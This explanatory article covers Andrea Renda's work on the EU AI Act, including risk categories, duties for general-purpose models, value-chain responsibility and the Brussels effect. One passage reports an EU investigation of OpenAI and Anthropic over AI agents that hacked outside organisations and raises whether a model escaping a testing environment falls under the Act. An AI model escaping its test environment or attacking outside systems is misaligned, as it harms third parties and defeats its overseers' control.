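# Andrea Renda on the EU AI Act, general-purpose AI and AI risk

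## Andrea Renda's role and the law under discussion

Andrea Renda is Director of Research at the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a think tank in Brussels, and teaches digital policy at the European University Institute in Florence. Much of Renda's work on artificial intelligence (AI) concerns the AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the Act in April 2021. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, adopted it in 2024. In between, Renda wrote about the draft, mostly with co-authors, and advised the institutions negotiating it.

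### Posts and advisory work

Renda studied economics in Rome, took a doctorate in law and economics at Erasmus University Rotterdam, and has directed research at CEPS since November 2023, according to CEPS's biographical page *Andrea Renda*. The page also lists many advisory roles, including co-chair of the working group on risk in the AI expert network of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and member of the international board that advises STOA, the European Parliament's panel on science and technology. Renda has sat on that board since October 2020, according to the European University Institute's *Andrea Renda*.

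Renda's role closest to the AI Act was a seat on the High-Level Expert Group on AI, which the Commission convened before it legislated. In 2019 the group published its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, which defined trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical, and both technically and socially robust. The guidelines set seven requirements: human agency and oversight; technical robustness and safety; privacy and data governance; transparency; diversity, non-discrimination and fairness; societal and environmental well-being; and accountability. They were not binding, but the Commission's 2021 draft of the Act included several of the requirements as legal duties, among them human oversight and robustness.

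Renda also worked on the evidence behind that draft. The Commission writes an impact assessment before it proposes a major law, and it paid for an outside study to support this one. In *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021) reviewed the known harms of AI, compared national policies, analysed 6,667 free-text answers and 408 position papers from a public consultation, and estimated what compliance would cost. Renda led the project, with twelve co-authors from CEPS and the consultancies ICF and Wavestone. The team concluded that the dangers of AI are "heavily dependent on the context and the specific use", which is the reasoning behind the Act's risk categories.

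The legal news service DataGuidance reported the cost estimate as 17% of total AI investment. That figure does not apply to all European spending on AI, because the Commission proposed heavy obligations only for high-risk systems, which it expected to make up 5 to 10% of the market. The team ran a separate projection for a law of that kind.

Renda's team supplied evidence for the Act but did not draft it, and the study carries a notice that it reflects only its authors' views. Euractiv's *The Tech Brief*, a podcast on EU technology policy, introduced Renda as having worked on the Act "since its conception" and advised policymakers during the negotiations. Renda's criticism of the draft is therefore partly criticism of a design that Renda's team had gathered the evidence for.

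### Categories by use

The Act sorts AI systems by what people use them for, and the European Commission describes four levels. The top level covers nine banned practices, such as social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. The second covers high-risk systems, which the law permits under strict conditions. These include safety components of regulated products, such as robot-assisted surgery, and a list of sensitive uses, such as sorting job applications, scoring exams or deciding who gets a loan. The third level carries only disclosure duties, such as telling people that they are dealing with a chatbot. Everything else, which is most AI now in use in the EU, carries no new duties.

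In this scheme, a system's use matters much more than its technique. Two companies might train much the same text classifier, one to catch spam and the other to rank job applicants. The spam filter falls in the lowest risk category, while the ranking tool is high-risk.

For high-risk systems, the Act divides duties between the provider and the deployer. The provider develops the system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. It must assess and reduce risks, use good-quality data, keep logs and documentation, design for human oversight, and make the system accurate and secure. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system, such as the employer with the ranking tool, and must oversee and monitor it. Both must report serious incidents.

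All of this assumes that someone can say what the system is for. Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024) point out in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* that a general-purpose AI model, such as the models behind ChatGPT, is hard to place in any of the categories because by definition it has no specific purpose. The same model can draft a birthday greeting and screen job applicants, and the company that trained it may not know about either use.

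The Commission's proposal predated ChatGPT by more than a year and a half. OpenAI released the chatbot on 30 November 2022, and by January it had an estimated 100 million monthly users. Parliament added rules for the kind of model behind ChatGPT to its version of June 2023, and how to regulate these models became one of the hardest questions in the trilogues, the closed negotiations on the final text.

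### The separate tier for general-purpose models

The negotiators responded by adding a second set of rules that applies to the model itself, however it is later used. The Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that shows significant generality, is "capable of competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks", and can be built into many other products. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), every provider of such a model must document it for the authorities and for companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training content.

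The Act places further duties on providers of models with "systemic risk", its term for large-scale harm that the most capable models could cause. These providers must assess and mitigate dangers that include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

Under Article 51 of the Act, a model is presumed to belong in the upper tier once its training has taken more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, or ten trillion trillion steps of arithmetic. A provider can contest the presumption, and the Commission can add a model below the threshold on other grounds, such as how many people use it. The measure is practical because a developer can count operations before release, without anyone having to agree on what the model is for. But it is only a proxy for capability, since two models trained with the same amount of computation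 can differ a good deal in what they can do.

### Dates and present status

The Act began to apply in stages, and a second law, the "digital omnibus" on AI, has since moved some of the dates. The omnibus is a package of amendments meant to simplify the Act.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 21 April 2021 | The Commission proposes the AI Act |
| 8 December 2023 | Parliament, Council and Commission reach a political agreement |
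| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight bans start to apply |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models start to apply |
| 19 November 2025 | The Commission proposes the omnibus |
| 27 July 2026 | The omnibus enters into force |
| 2 August 2026 | Most remaining rules apply; the Commission can enforce the duties on general-purpose models |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties start for high-risk uses such as recruitment and credit |
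| 2 August 2028 | Duties start for high-risk AI inside regulated products |

Without the omnibus, the duties for recruitment, credit and the other sensitive uses would have begun in August 2026. The recitals of the omnibus, formally the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), attribute the delay to late preparation. The technical standards that tell companies how to meet the requirements were behind schedule, and so were the national bodies that should check compliance. The omnibus also softened a duty to train staff in AI, added the ninth ban, on systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, and gave the Commission's AI Office more power over systems that run on general-purpose models.

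In December 2026, the Act's rules for high-risk uses, which the Commission designed first, are still a year from taking effect. The rules for general-purpose AI, which negotiators added late, are already in force, and the AI Office enforces them. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, have it withdrawn from the market, and fine its provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, the office prefers to start with technical talks and hold these powers in reserve.

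Mätzler wrote in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (2026) that the AI Office sent its first formal requests to model providers on 24 August, three weeks after its powers began. By mid-October the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The case raises the question of whether the Act covers a model that escapes from a testing environment. Much of the law depends on a product being placed on the market, and a model under test may not have been.

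According to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the Commission has since asked both companies how many incidents occurred, where they affected the EU and what the companies changed afterwards. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, publishes the newsletter. In late November the Commission was still collecting information, and three civil society groups were urging EU leaders in an open letter to go further, if necessary as far as fines and removal from the market.

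### The dispute over what counts as AI

In the abstract of a 2022 paper on the AI value chain, which appears on CEPS's *EU Artificial Intelligence Act* page, Renda and Alex Engler, then a fellow at the Brookings Institution, called the 2021 draft "an ambitious and welcome attempt" to make rules for AI. Their one large objection was that it was based on a linear picture of how AI is made, in which one company places a given system on the market.

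The law had to define an AI system before anyone could argue about who was responsible for one. The Commission had proposed a broad definition with an annex of techniques. The Council wanted a narrower one, limited to systems that "infer" how to complete a task and have "elements of autonomy", which many took to mean little more than machine learning. *What's in a name?* (Renda and Engler, 2023) defended the broad definition.

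Their best argument starts from the person affected by the decision. Someone denied a benefit by a computer cannot see inside a neural network, or inside a simple formula unless the agency discloses it. An error in the person's file does the same damage in both cases, and researchers have found racial and gender bias in programs dating back to the 1970s. If simple systems can do comparable harm, there is no good reason to exclude them from a law that protects people from harm.

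Renda and Engler also argued that a narrow definition could encourage companies to avoid the law. A company that has trained a machine-learning model can often rewrite it as step-by-step code, which might fall outside the law although it makes the same decisions. Other companies might choose a worse technique from the start to stay out of scope. Many products mix techniques, so a narrow definition would also leave their makers unsure which parts the law covered. A broad definition would go out of date more slowly and be closer to those used abroad. Renda and Engler thought this similarity was necessary for the "Brussels effect", the spread of EU rules beyond the EU, though both had doubts that it would happen.

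Critics replied that a broad definition would regulate nearly all software. Renda and Engler answered that two filters would prevent this: the annex of techniques and the risk categories. The annex was a weak filter, since it listed statistical methods, search and optimisation alongside machine learning, and it is hard to think of much analytical software that uses none of these. Most of the narrowing therefore came from the risk categories. Renda and Engler conceded that these too might cover trivial applications. They proposed that the Act keep a broad definition and that a well-resourced AI Office then work out with each sector's regulators which techniques and applications deserved the high-risk label there. This would have meant a wait for guidance and some risk that countries would diverge, as they acknowledged.

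The final text defines an AI system, in the wording that Simmons & Simmons' *What is AI?* reproduces, as a machine-based system that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". This follows the OECD's definition closely, as Renda and Engler had suggested, and the annex of techniques is gone. But the definition keeps the Council's verb, "infers", and recital 12 of the Act excludes systems that only execute rules written by people, although Renda and Engler's strongest argument was for covering simple rule-based software.

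That may not matter much. When the Commission issued guidelines on the definition in February 2025, the law firm Linklaters complained in *EU – Guidance on “AI systems”* that they left many cases unclear. But it added that the question made largely no practical difference outside the few heavily regulated uses, where the technology will often plainly be AI. This supports Renda and Engler's claim that falling under the definition does not amount to regulation. It also makes the choice of definition less important than they had suggested when they warned of a "disastrous outcome" if the EU got it wrong.

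### The Act among other EU laws

The other worry was how the Act would fit with other EU laws. Renda and three co-authors compared the draft with 14 pieces of EU legislation in *The AI Act and emerging EU digital acquis* (Bogucki, Engler and colleagues, 2022), a CEPS paper partly funded by the Future of Life Institute. (The "acquis" is the body of existing EU law.) They counted 35 overlaps, gaps and inconsistencies.

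Many of these concern the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. For example, the draft required high-risk systems to record their operation automatically, while the GDPR requires organisations to keep as little personal data as they can. The draft also made the company that built a system responsible for assessing its risks, while the GDPR gave that responsibility to the organisation using it. The laws' terms clashed too, with the draft calling this organisation the "user". Bogucki and colleagues found that word confusing and preferred "deployer", as the 2021 study had.

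The final Act uses the term "deployer". It also bans emotion recognition at work and in schools, whereas the authors had criticised the draft for treating the technology as a limited risk. It exempts systems that serve only scientific research, as they had asked. Members of Parliament and campaign groups were pressing for several of the same changes, so these changes don't prove that the paper influenced the Act.

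The broader complaint has lasted. Three years later, Graux, Garstka and colleagues (2025), in *Interplay between the AI Act and the EU digital legislative framework*, a study for Parliament's industry committee, still found duplicate assessments and redundant logging duties under the AI Act and the GDPR. They thought most of the obligations were reasonable individually and that the problem was their combined load. The German think tank cep reached a similar view in Küsters, Eckhardt and Vöpel's *A Comment on the EU Digital Fitness Check* (2026), which describes competing definitions and diverging enforcement across the EU's digital laws. The omnibus deals with part of the problem by letting the Commission switch off particular AI Act requirements for products whose own safety laws already give equal protection.

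But Renda and the co-authors also wanted stronger enforcement, and wanted the Act to cover AI with both civilian and military uses. They said that perhaps the most significant gap was the risk from several AI systems interacting, because the draft was based on the idea of "one AI system – one risk – one user". Systems that were each harmless enough to escape the high-risk category might together do serious damage, and no provider would have had to assess that possibility. Renda and the co-authors thought a forthcoming liability law might cover such cases. The Commission proposed that law two weeks after the paper appeared and withdrew the proposal in 2025.

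## Who should carry the legal duties for general-purpose AI models

The draft Act treated each AI system as having one provider and one user. This fitted general-purpose models badly, because hundreds of companies may build on the same model. In *Reconciling the AI Value Chain with the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act*, Engler and Renda (2022) asked which of these companies should carry the legal duties. The Future of Life Institute funded the paper, which came out two months before ChatGPT.

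### How companies share the work

The AI value chain is the set of organisations and steps that takes an AI system from development into use. Engler and Renda found seven common types of value chain. The draft AI Act worked well for a company that develops a system for its own use, and for one that sells access to finished software for a single purpose.

The draft worked less well when several companies shaped the system. A contractor might build a system to order for a bank, or a vendor might sell a product that keeps learning from its customers' data. A company might buy a trained model and fine-tune it, which means training it further on narrower data, or combine several models in one product. A vendor might also sell code that trains a model but supply no data. American colleges buy such software to set tuition prices. The vendor never sees a college's data, and the college has little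 access to the code. Neither can assess the finished system alone, but the draft would have made one of them responsible for it.

The draft also gave companies some say in who was responsible. A contractor that built a system to order did not count as its provider, so a developer could avoid the Act's duties by selling its work as a service. A customer became the provider if it made a "substantial modification", but the original vendor decided in its own compliance assessment which changes counted as substantial.

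Developers of general-purpose models could avoid the draft's duties even more easily, because a model with no particular purpose could not count as high-risk. Engler and Renda concluded that these developers would "usually, perhaps almost always" escape the duties.

Engler and Renda borrowed a test from the legal scholar Guido Calabresi, which assigns responsibility to the "cheapest cost avoider", the party best able to identify a risk and act to reduce it. With AI, the party best able to identify a risk may not be the one best able to reduce it. The developer knows the model but not how customers will use it, while the deployer can monitor the system in use and intervene but doesn't know how the model works. Engler and Renda therefore wanted the companies to share information, and wanted duties to depend on who knew the model best and who chose the data. Their approach describes the problem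 well, but it is hard to turn into a legal rule that companies can apply in advance.

### A recruitment tool on someone else's model

Suppose a small firm uses a large developer's language model to build a tool that ranks job applicants, then sells the tool to employers. Under the Act as adopted, the small firm is the provider of a high-risk system and must show that the tool complies. The employers are deployers. The developer has its own duties as the provider of a general-purpose model, but it does not have to certify the recruitment tool. If an employer instead set up a general chatbot to rank applicants, the employer would probably become the provider of a high-risk system. Whether a rejected applicant could claim damages depends on other laws, such as those against discrimination.

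What the small firm can check depends partly on how it gets the model. Many developers offer only an application programming interface (API), which lets the firm's software send text to the model and receive an answer. The firm can still run many tests this way, such as sending in pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's name and comparing the scores. But it can't examine the model's inner workings, and it can alter the model only through whatever fine-tuning the developer offers. It also pays for every test, and the developer may cap the number of requests.

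If the firm has the model itself, it can run as many tests as its hardware allows, retrain the model and check whether the scores improve. It still won't have the training data, which doesn't come with the model.

Engler and Renda thought it would be very difficult, and at times "functionally impossible", to meet the high-risk requirements through an API. That looks too strong for this example, since comparing CVs through an API can reveal the kind of bias that matters most. The firm does need the developer's documentation to explain where a bias came from, but it would need that whether or not it held the model.

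### The six recommendations

The paper's first recommendation was to discourage API-only access for high-risk uses without banning it. Lawmakers could require model developers to work with their customers before and after a product went on sale, or encourage developers to give them the model itself, with thorough documentation.

The second was "soft commitments" for model developers. Developers would state which uses they had designed their models for and which they considered unsafe, and might suggest precautions. They could also sign a voluntary code of conduct that applied the principles of trustworthy AI, in proportion to what they could know at the time. Some of the proposals were firmer, as Engler and Renda wrote of "requiring" developers to state the intended uses, and elsewhere suggested duties to document models and run internal checks.

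They argued that no developer, however responsible, can foresee everything customers will do with a general-purpose model, so it can't assess the model for every use. This is a good reason not to demand such assessments, but a weaker one for leaving other duties voluntary, because a developer can describe its training data and test for common faults without knowing its customers. The paper left open whether the market would make developers share enough information without regulation.

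The proposal to state intended uses is also less practical now. Engler and Renda pointed out that DeepMind had trained its Gato model on 604 distinct tasks. A developer could at least describe those tasks, but people now use chatbots for many tasks that nobody listed in training.

Engler and Renda also wanted to exempt the release of open-source models from the Act, meaning models that anyone may download in full under an open licence. A company that used such a model for hiring or lending would still have to comply. The developers might be academics or volunteers in several countries, and public release lets outsiders examine a model for faults. Engler and Renda feared that legal uncertainty would discourage research and bring little benefit to consumers.

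A developer can cut off an API customer who misuses a model but can't recall a model that people have downloaded. The paper gives this difference as one reason open-source developers would struggle with the Council's proposed rules on misuse. It is also a reason to ask more of them before release, at least when a model could do serious harm.

The other three recommendations were narrower. The Act should discourage high-risk software that comes without data or a trained model, like the tuition software. It should make clear who counts as the provider in common business arrangements. It should also adopt Parliament's proposed duties for deployers, who would have to tell people when a high-risk system makes decisions about them and have trained staff oversee the system.

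### The dispute over foundation models

When the paper appeared, the Council was already considering much stricter rules. Its November 2021 draft, written under Slovenia's presidency, had stated that general-purpose systems would not trigger the Act's requirements. The French presidency reversed this in May 2022. Under the French text, the developer of any general-purpose system that could become part of a high-risk one had to register the system in an EU database and meet many of the high-risk requirements, including those on risk management, data governance and accuracy. The text exempted small and medium-sized companies. It also exempted developers that ruled out all high-risk uses, unless they had reason to expect misuse.

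The best argument for this approach is that model developers are often large technology companies with more money and knowledge than their customers. Fixing a fault once in the model is also cheaper than leaving every customer to find it. Engler and Renda replied that a developer's assessment could not cover all later uses, and that customers should not take it as a guarantee for their own products. They also warned that developers might sell narrower models to avoid the rules. The Council retreated somewhat in December 2022. According to *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, its negotiating position left the details to later legislation and still let developers avoid the duties by excluding high-risk uses.

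Parliament's position of June 2023 placed duties on developers of "foundation models", the kind of model behind systems like ChatGPT, regardless of how the models were later used. Developers would have had to work with independent experts to identify and reduce foreseeable harm to health, safety, basic rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law. Developers of generative models would also have had to publish summaries of the copyrighted data used in training and design the models not to produce illegal content.

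The International Bar Association's *The regulation of foundation models in the EU AI Act* reports that supporters of regulating the whole production chain compared foundation models to a wholesale component in telecoms. If the component is faulty, every product built on it may be faulty too. This partly answers the objection that developers can't foresee later uses, since they can test for some faults in advance. But it is much harder to see how a developer would test a model for risks to democracy.

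In autumn 2023, Spain, which then held the Council presidency, proposed two tiers, with light duties for all foundation models and heavier ones for the most important. Stanford CRFM, a university centre that studies these models, supported this approach as a compromise. It reviewed a list of proposed disclosures and judged that most would cost developers very little because they already had the information, though this estimate left out the cost of lawyers. For the upper tier, it wanted outside audits and incident reports, with models selected by their demonstrated effect on society, such as the number of people using products built on them.

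Stanford CRFM also made a strong argument against relying on voluntary arrangements: model developers often have much more bargaining power than their customers. The small recruitment firm can ask a large developer for documentation but has little leverage if the developer refuses.

France, Germany and Italy opposed any statutory rules for foundation models. In a joint paper of 18 November 2023, reported in Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*, they argued that the risks lie in how people apply AI, not in the technology itself. They proposed "mandatory self-regulation" through a code of conduct. Developers would publish technical information about their models and would face sanctions only after repeated breaches.

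The case for this is reasonable. A biased recruitment tool harms applicants whichever model it contains, while the same model in a spell-checker may harm nobody. The three governments also objected to putting "untested norms" into law, according to Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023). Rules written for a fast-changing technology may soon be out of date. The French developer Mistral complained about the burden of compliance. But the European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents smaller technology companies, wanted requirements for foundation models. Its members are more likely to be in the position of the recruitment firm, which would have to answer for its product however little the developer told it.

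Engler and Renda had also recommended a code of conduct, but a voluntary one. They proposed it when the alternative was to put general-purpose models through a procedure designed for high-risk products. They intended it to make dealings between developers and customers easier, alongside the other measures to make developers share information. The three governments' code would have been mandatory, but its purpose was to keep binding rules for foundation models out of the Act. The Future of Life Institute, which had funded the 2022 paper, was by then among the groups calling for such rules.

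### What Renda said in 2023

The podcast Diritto al Digitale introduced Renda as an adviser to the rapporteurs, the members of Parliament responsible for the Act. On 15 June 2023, the day after Parliament adopted its position, Renda gave a talk to Italian researchers. In the abstract, *È possibile regolamentare l'intelligenza artificiale?*, Renda (2023) wrote that foundation models had sped up regulation and that agreement was growing on the need to regulate "at least some high-risk AI uses".

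*The man behind the AI Act* (2023), a podcast interview released two weeks later, is about the law's main challenge and what negotiators should improve in the trilogues. According to Euractiv's description, Renda was also taking part in discussions between the EU and the United States on an AI code of conduct. The EU was working on the code and the Act at the same time, so his involvement does not imply that he opposed binding rules.

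The published summaries of these appearances don't cover which duties model developers should have. All the dated ones came before the French, German and Italian paper, so they can't show what Renda thought of it. It is unclear whether ChatGPT changed the view in the 2022 paper.

### What became law

The agreement of December 2023 followed the tiered approach, with binding duties in both tiers. The 2022 recommendations had mixed success.

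| Recommendation in 2022 | In the law by December 2026? |
|---|---|
| Discourage API-only access for high-risk uses | No, but suppliers must cooperate with high-risk providers |
| Soft commitments for model developers | Overtaken by binding duties |
| Discourage high-risk software sold without data or a trained model | No |
| Exempt open-source release | Partly |
| Clarify who counts as the provider | Partly, with Commission guidelines to follow |
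| Add duties for deployers | Yes |

The paper was right about the weakness of the Council's 2022 text. The final Act requires things a developer can do without knowing each customer, such as documenting what the model can and can't do. It does not require developers to assess a general-purpose model for every foreseeable high-risk use. Much of what the Act requires resembles the information Engler and Renda wanted developers to share, but the Act makes sharing it compulsory.

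The Commission also published a voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025, with commitments on transparency, copyright and systemic risk (Jahangir, 2025, *How the EU's Voluntary AI Code is Testing Industry and Regulators Alike*). Companies can sign it to help show that they meet their legal duties, and those that don't sign have the same duties but must show compliance in another way. Under the 2022 proposal, developers would have followed a code without having most of these duties. Unlike under the French, German and Italian plan, a company can be fined for breaking the law without first breaching a code repeatedly.

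The open-source exemption is narrower than the paper recommended. Under Article 53 of the Act, developers don't have to prepare the usual technical documentation if they release a model under a free and open-source licence and publish its weights (the numbers that training produces) and information about its design and use. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Models with systemic risk get no exemption from the documentation duties. The Act therefore follows the argument for openness for most models, but for the most capable ones it gives more weight to the danger that a release can't be undone.

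The 2026 amendments on cooperation come closest to the paper's main concern. The Act already required the provider of a high-risk system to agree in writing with its suppliers on the information, technical access and help they would give. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) now lists AI models among the supplies covered and allows fines for breaches. If a company turns another's AI system into a high-risk one, the original provider must share sufficient technical documentation and known failure modes, and give access for testing where relevant. According to A&amp;O Shearman's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), none of the three institutions included these changes in its opening position.

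There are still gaps, since the original provider of a system owes no such help if it has clearly said that others may not turn the system into a high-risk one. The French text of 2022 denied a similar exemption to developers who had reason to expect misuse, but the current article has no such condition.

The duty to make a written agreement has no opt-out of this kind, but it is hard to apply when the companies have never dealt with each other. For example, the recruitment firm might buy access through a cloud company, or build on one company's assistant that runs on another company's model. Schnurr (2026) proposes in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* that information should then pass from company to company along existing contracts. Only suppliers with a direct contract concerning the high-risk system would have duties under this part of the Act.

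Schnurr worries that suppliers may refuse to serve high-risk customers if the duties are vague or excessive, which could keep useful AI out of fields such as medicine. The proposal would be practical, but it would also suit large suppliers. Apple and Microsoft were among the companies that gave support or input to the paper's series. A model developer two contracts away would owe the recruitment firm nothing directly. Schnurr acknowledges that regulators would have to explain how far up the supply chain the duties extend.

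For recruitment tools, the cooperation rules apply only from 2 December 2027, when the rest of the high-risk duties also start to apply. Until then, the small firm can use the documentation that the Act already requires from model developers, but it has to negotiate for anything more.

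## Whether EU rules will spread, and what Europe should add to them

Companies that sell worldwide often find it cheaper to follow one set of rules everywhere than to make a different product for each region. If the EU has the strictest rules, they may follow those rules in other countries too. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls this the "Brussels effect", and many EU politicians expected the AI Act to produce it. Renda has argued since 2022 that the EU can't rely on the effect, and that Europe also needs foreign partners and its own technology.

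### How the effect works

Bradford (2021), in *The European Union in a globalised world*, describes two forms of the Brussels effect. In the "de facto" form, companies adapt their products to EU rules and sell the same products elsewhere, without any foreign government having to agree. In the "de jure" form, other governments pass similar laws. Companies that already follow EU rules may lobby for such laws, and a government with few specialists may prefer copying a detailed law to writing its own. Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, gives the GDPR as an example of both forms. Apple and Google adopted its standards for their global markets, and it inspired privacy laws in Brazil and California.

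Bradford sets five conditions for the effect:

- **Market size.** The market is too large and wealthy for companies to give up.
- **Regulatory capacity.** The regulator has the expertise and powers to enforce its rules.
- **Strict rules.** If the rules were no stricter than those elsewhere, companies would have nothing to change.
- **Demand that can't move away.** Investors can take their money to another country, but consumers mostly stay where they are.
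- **Products that companies can't split by region.** Separate versions are impossible or cost too much.

Bradford thinks the last condition best explains which rules spread. For AI, whether it holds depends on the product. In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Siegmann and Anderljung applied similar conditions to the Commission's draft. They expected a de facto effect for medical devices and some software for managing workers, but less of one for credit scoring, where markets are more regional. They thought the effect might reach foundation models too, because developers would want products built on their models to meet EU requirements by default.

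Alex Engler, who wrote with Renda about the AI value chain, expected EU rules to spread less. In Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact*, Engler used LinkedIn as an example of a service that is hard to run differently in Europe. Its algorithms for placing job advertisements learn from a worldwide network of users, so a change made for Europe would probably affect everyone. But a company that builds CV-screening models for individual employers already makes different models for different jobs and languages. It could follow the Act in Europe and skip the expensive parts, such as human oversight, elsewhere. By this reasoning, the small recruitment firm in the earlier example would do little to spread EU rules.

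### Renda's argument in 2022

In *Beyond the Brussels effect* (2022), a policy brief for the Foundation for European Progressive Studies (FEPS), a centre-left think tank, Renda argued that the Brussels effect exists, but that public debate exaggerates it and that it may gradually weaken. Renda wrote that making rules would not be a viable strategy on its own in future. To keep a leading role, the EU would also need to build coalitions and develop a "self-standing, semi-open technology stack" (the layers that digital services run on, from chips and networks to cloud computing and software).

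There is good reason to expect the effect to weaken, because several of Bradford's conditions for it can change. The EU's regulatory capacity gives it an advantage only while other governments have less. Engler cites a CEPS report warning that Europe could lose this advantage as other countries invested in their own regulators. Other powers can also offer rival models. In *China Is Building an Alternative to the Brussels Effect on Data*, Decarolis (2026) describes how Beijing promotes data rules based on state control and national security while the EU is simplifying its own.

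By contrast, Competition Policy International's *If the “Brussels effect” fades in tech markets* (2025) attributes the effect mainly to Europe's openness and its position as the world's largest importer of digital services. If that is right, Europe can influence how foreign technology companies behave without having large ones of its own. But the article also reports that technology firms are increasingly withholding new services from Europeans and blaming EU law. Even though European consumers can't move away, companies can delay selling to them, which weakens the EU's position most in fields like AI, where Europeans have few products of their own to turn to. This is a good reason to want a European stack.

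### The view in August 2025

Three years later, with the Act adopted, Renda said in an interview published by the Spanish think tank Funcas that "replicating" it elsewhere would be difficult (*Europe's AI moment*, 2025). He pointed out that the Act had taken six to seven years to prepare, that lawmakers had rewritten entire sections as AI changed, and that many other countries had meanwhile given up on regulating AI.

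Renda said that regulation is "not an innovation killer" if lawmakers write it properly, and that companies of all sizes want better rules rather than fewer. That condition matters because a study Renda co-wrote found problems with the EU's rules in practice. Balland, Grabova and colleagues (2025) wrote the study, *Generative AI and foundation models in the EU*, for the European Economic and Social Committee, which advises the EU institutions on behalf of employers, workers and civil society. They counted the EU's willingness to legislate as a strength and its high regulatory burdens as a weakness. They also suggested that the EU consider delaying parts of the Act until the technical standards were ready, which it did in 2026.

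In the interview, Renda also called Donald Trump "the best hope we have for the Brussels Effect right now". Renda argued that deregulation in the United States had led many companies and investors to see the EU as a more stable and trustworthy place to develop AI.

This differs somewhat from the mechanism Bradford describes, in which companies follow EU rules because they need to keep their European customers. Renda was describing companies that might prefer to work under those rules. US deregulation could draw some of them to Europe, but it also gives companies more to gain from a separate, less restricted product for Americans. Europe would also start far behind, since US companies received over 80% of private investment in generative AI between 2018 and 2024, by Balland and colleagues' count. And the EU has since made its rules less predictable by changing their dates.

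### Few imitators so far

The evidence mostly supports Renda's doubts that other governments will copy the Act. A survey by CEPA, a think tank in Washington, found few imitators. Peru had passed laws that resemble the Act, but analysts doubted that it could enforce them. Canada and Brazil had drafted similar bills. Canada's lapsed in January 2025, when its parliament was prorogued, and Brazil's passed the Senate in late 2024 after industry weakened some of the high-risk provisions. Norway is adopting the Act, but it has close ties to the EU's single market. Switzerland chose limited changes to existing laws, and Britain, Japan, Singapore, Australia and New Zealand preferred lighter approaches.

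South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, uses the EU's language of risk and transparency but doesn't require heavy inspections before launch. Developers of "high-impact" systems file a risk review, and outside certification is optional. The maximum fine is 30 million won (about EUR 21,000), while EU fines can reach 7% of a company's worldwide turnover.

CEPA gives several reasons why other countries have not copied the Act. It combines product safety checks with tests for fundamental rights, so even EU lawyers find it hard to follow. It also requires companies to spend a lot before they can sell anything. And while almost all governments agreed on the need to protect privacy, many expect AI to do more good than harm.

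Crum suggests that the Brussels effect is the wrong model for AI. With a technology this uncertain, no regulator knows which rules will work, so governments try different approaches, watch each other and copy selectively. Political scientists call this "experimentalist governance". The EU influences other governments but also learns from them. Crum based this prediction on the nature of AI and the text of the Act, before most of the Act's rules applied, but South Korea's law fits it well.

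The de facto effect is harder to judge. *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?*, a 2026 opinion article in The Brussels Times, cites a Thomson Reuters Foundation analysis of almost 3,000 companies. Nearly half of those that mentioned the Act in their disclosures were headquartered outside the EU, most often in the United States. This shows that foreign companies pay attention to the Act, which they would have to do anyway to sell in Europe, but not that they apply its rules to customers elsewhere. The article warns that "influence is not the same as impact" and reports that some US firms have responded to earlier EU digital laws by redesigning only their European services.

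The clearest predictions of a de facto effect also remain untested, because Siegmann and Anderljung expected it above all for high-risk products, and the duties for those do not apply yet. Some rules for general-purpose models already have effects abroad almost automatically. For example, once a developer publishes a summary of its training content for the EU, people everywhere can read it.

Some critics object to EU digital rules because they think the rules do spread. *How the Brussels Effect Hinders Innovation in the Global South* (2026), from the US think tank ITIF, describes EU-style digital rules as "regulatory imperialism" that raises costs for local firms in poorer countries. Its main evidence concerns laws modelled on the GDPR. If it is right about those costs, governments have a good reason not to adopt EU-style rules for AI.

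The EU's moves to change its own rules have added to doubts that they will spread. Tech Policy Press' *The DMA's Brussels Effect Tested and Contested* reports that some observers declared the Brussels effect "dead" when the Commission proposed the digital omnibus in November 2025. Kamath and Teevan, in *Beyond the 'Brussels effect'*, think it is changing instead. They want the EU to develop open protocols and standards with countries such as India, Brazil and Japan, similar to the coalition strategy Renda proposed in 2022.

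### Two attempts at cooperation

Renda was already working on such cooperation. In 2019 CEPS and the Brookings Institution founded the Forum for Cooperation on AI, which Renda now leads with Cameron Kerry and Elham Tabassi of Brookings. It brings outside experts together with senior officials from Australia, Canada, the EU, Japan, Singapore, Britain and the United States. According to Brookings, the aim is to find ways to cooperate on regulation, technical standards and research.

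After nine meetings, five of the organisers, including Renda and Engler, published a progress report, *Strengthening international cooperation on AI* (Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues, 2021). They argued that by working together, governments could advance research, support democratic principles, make trade easier and keep their rules consistent. They made 15 recommendations on regulation, standards and joint research projects. Nadine Dorries, the British minister for digital policy, called the report a "helpful step".

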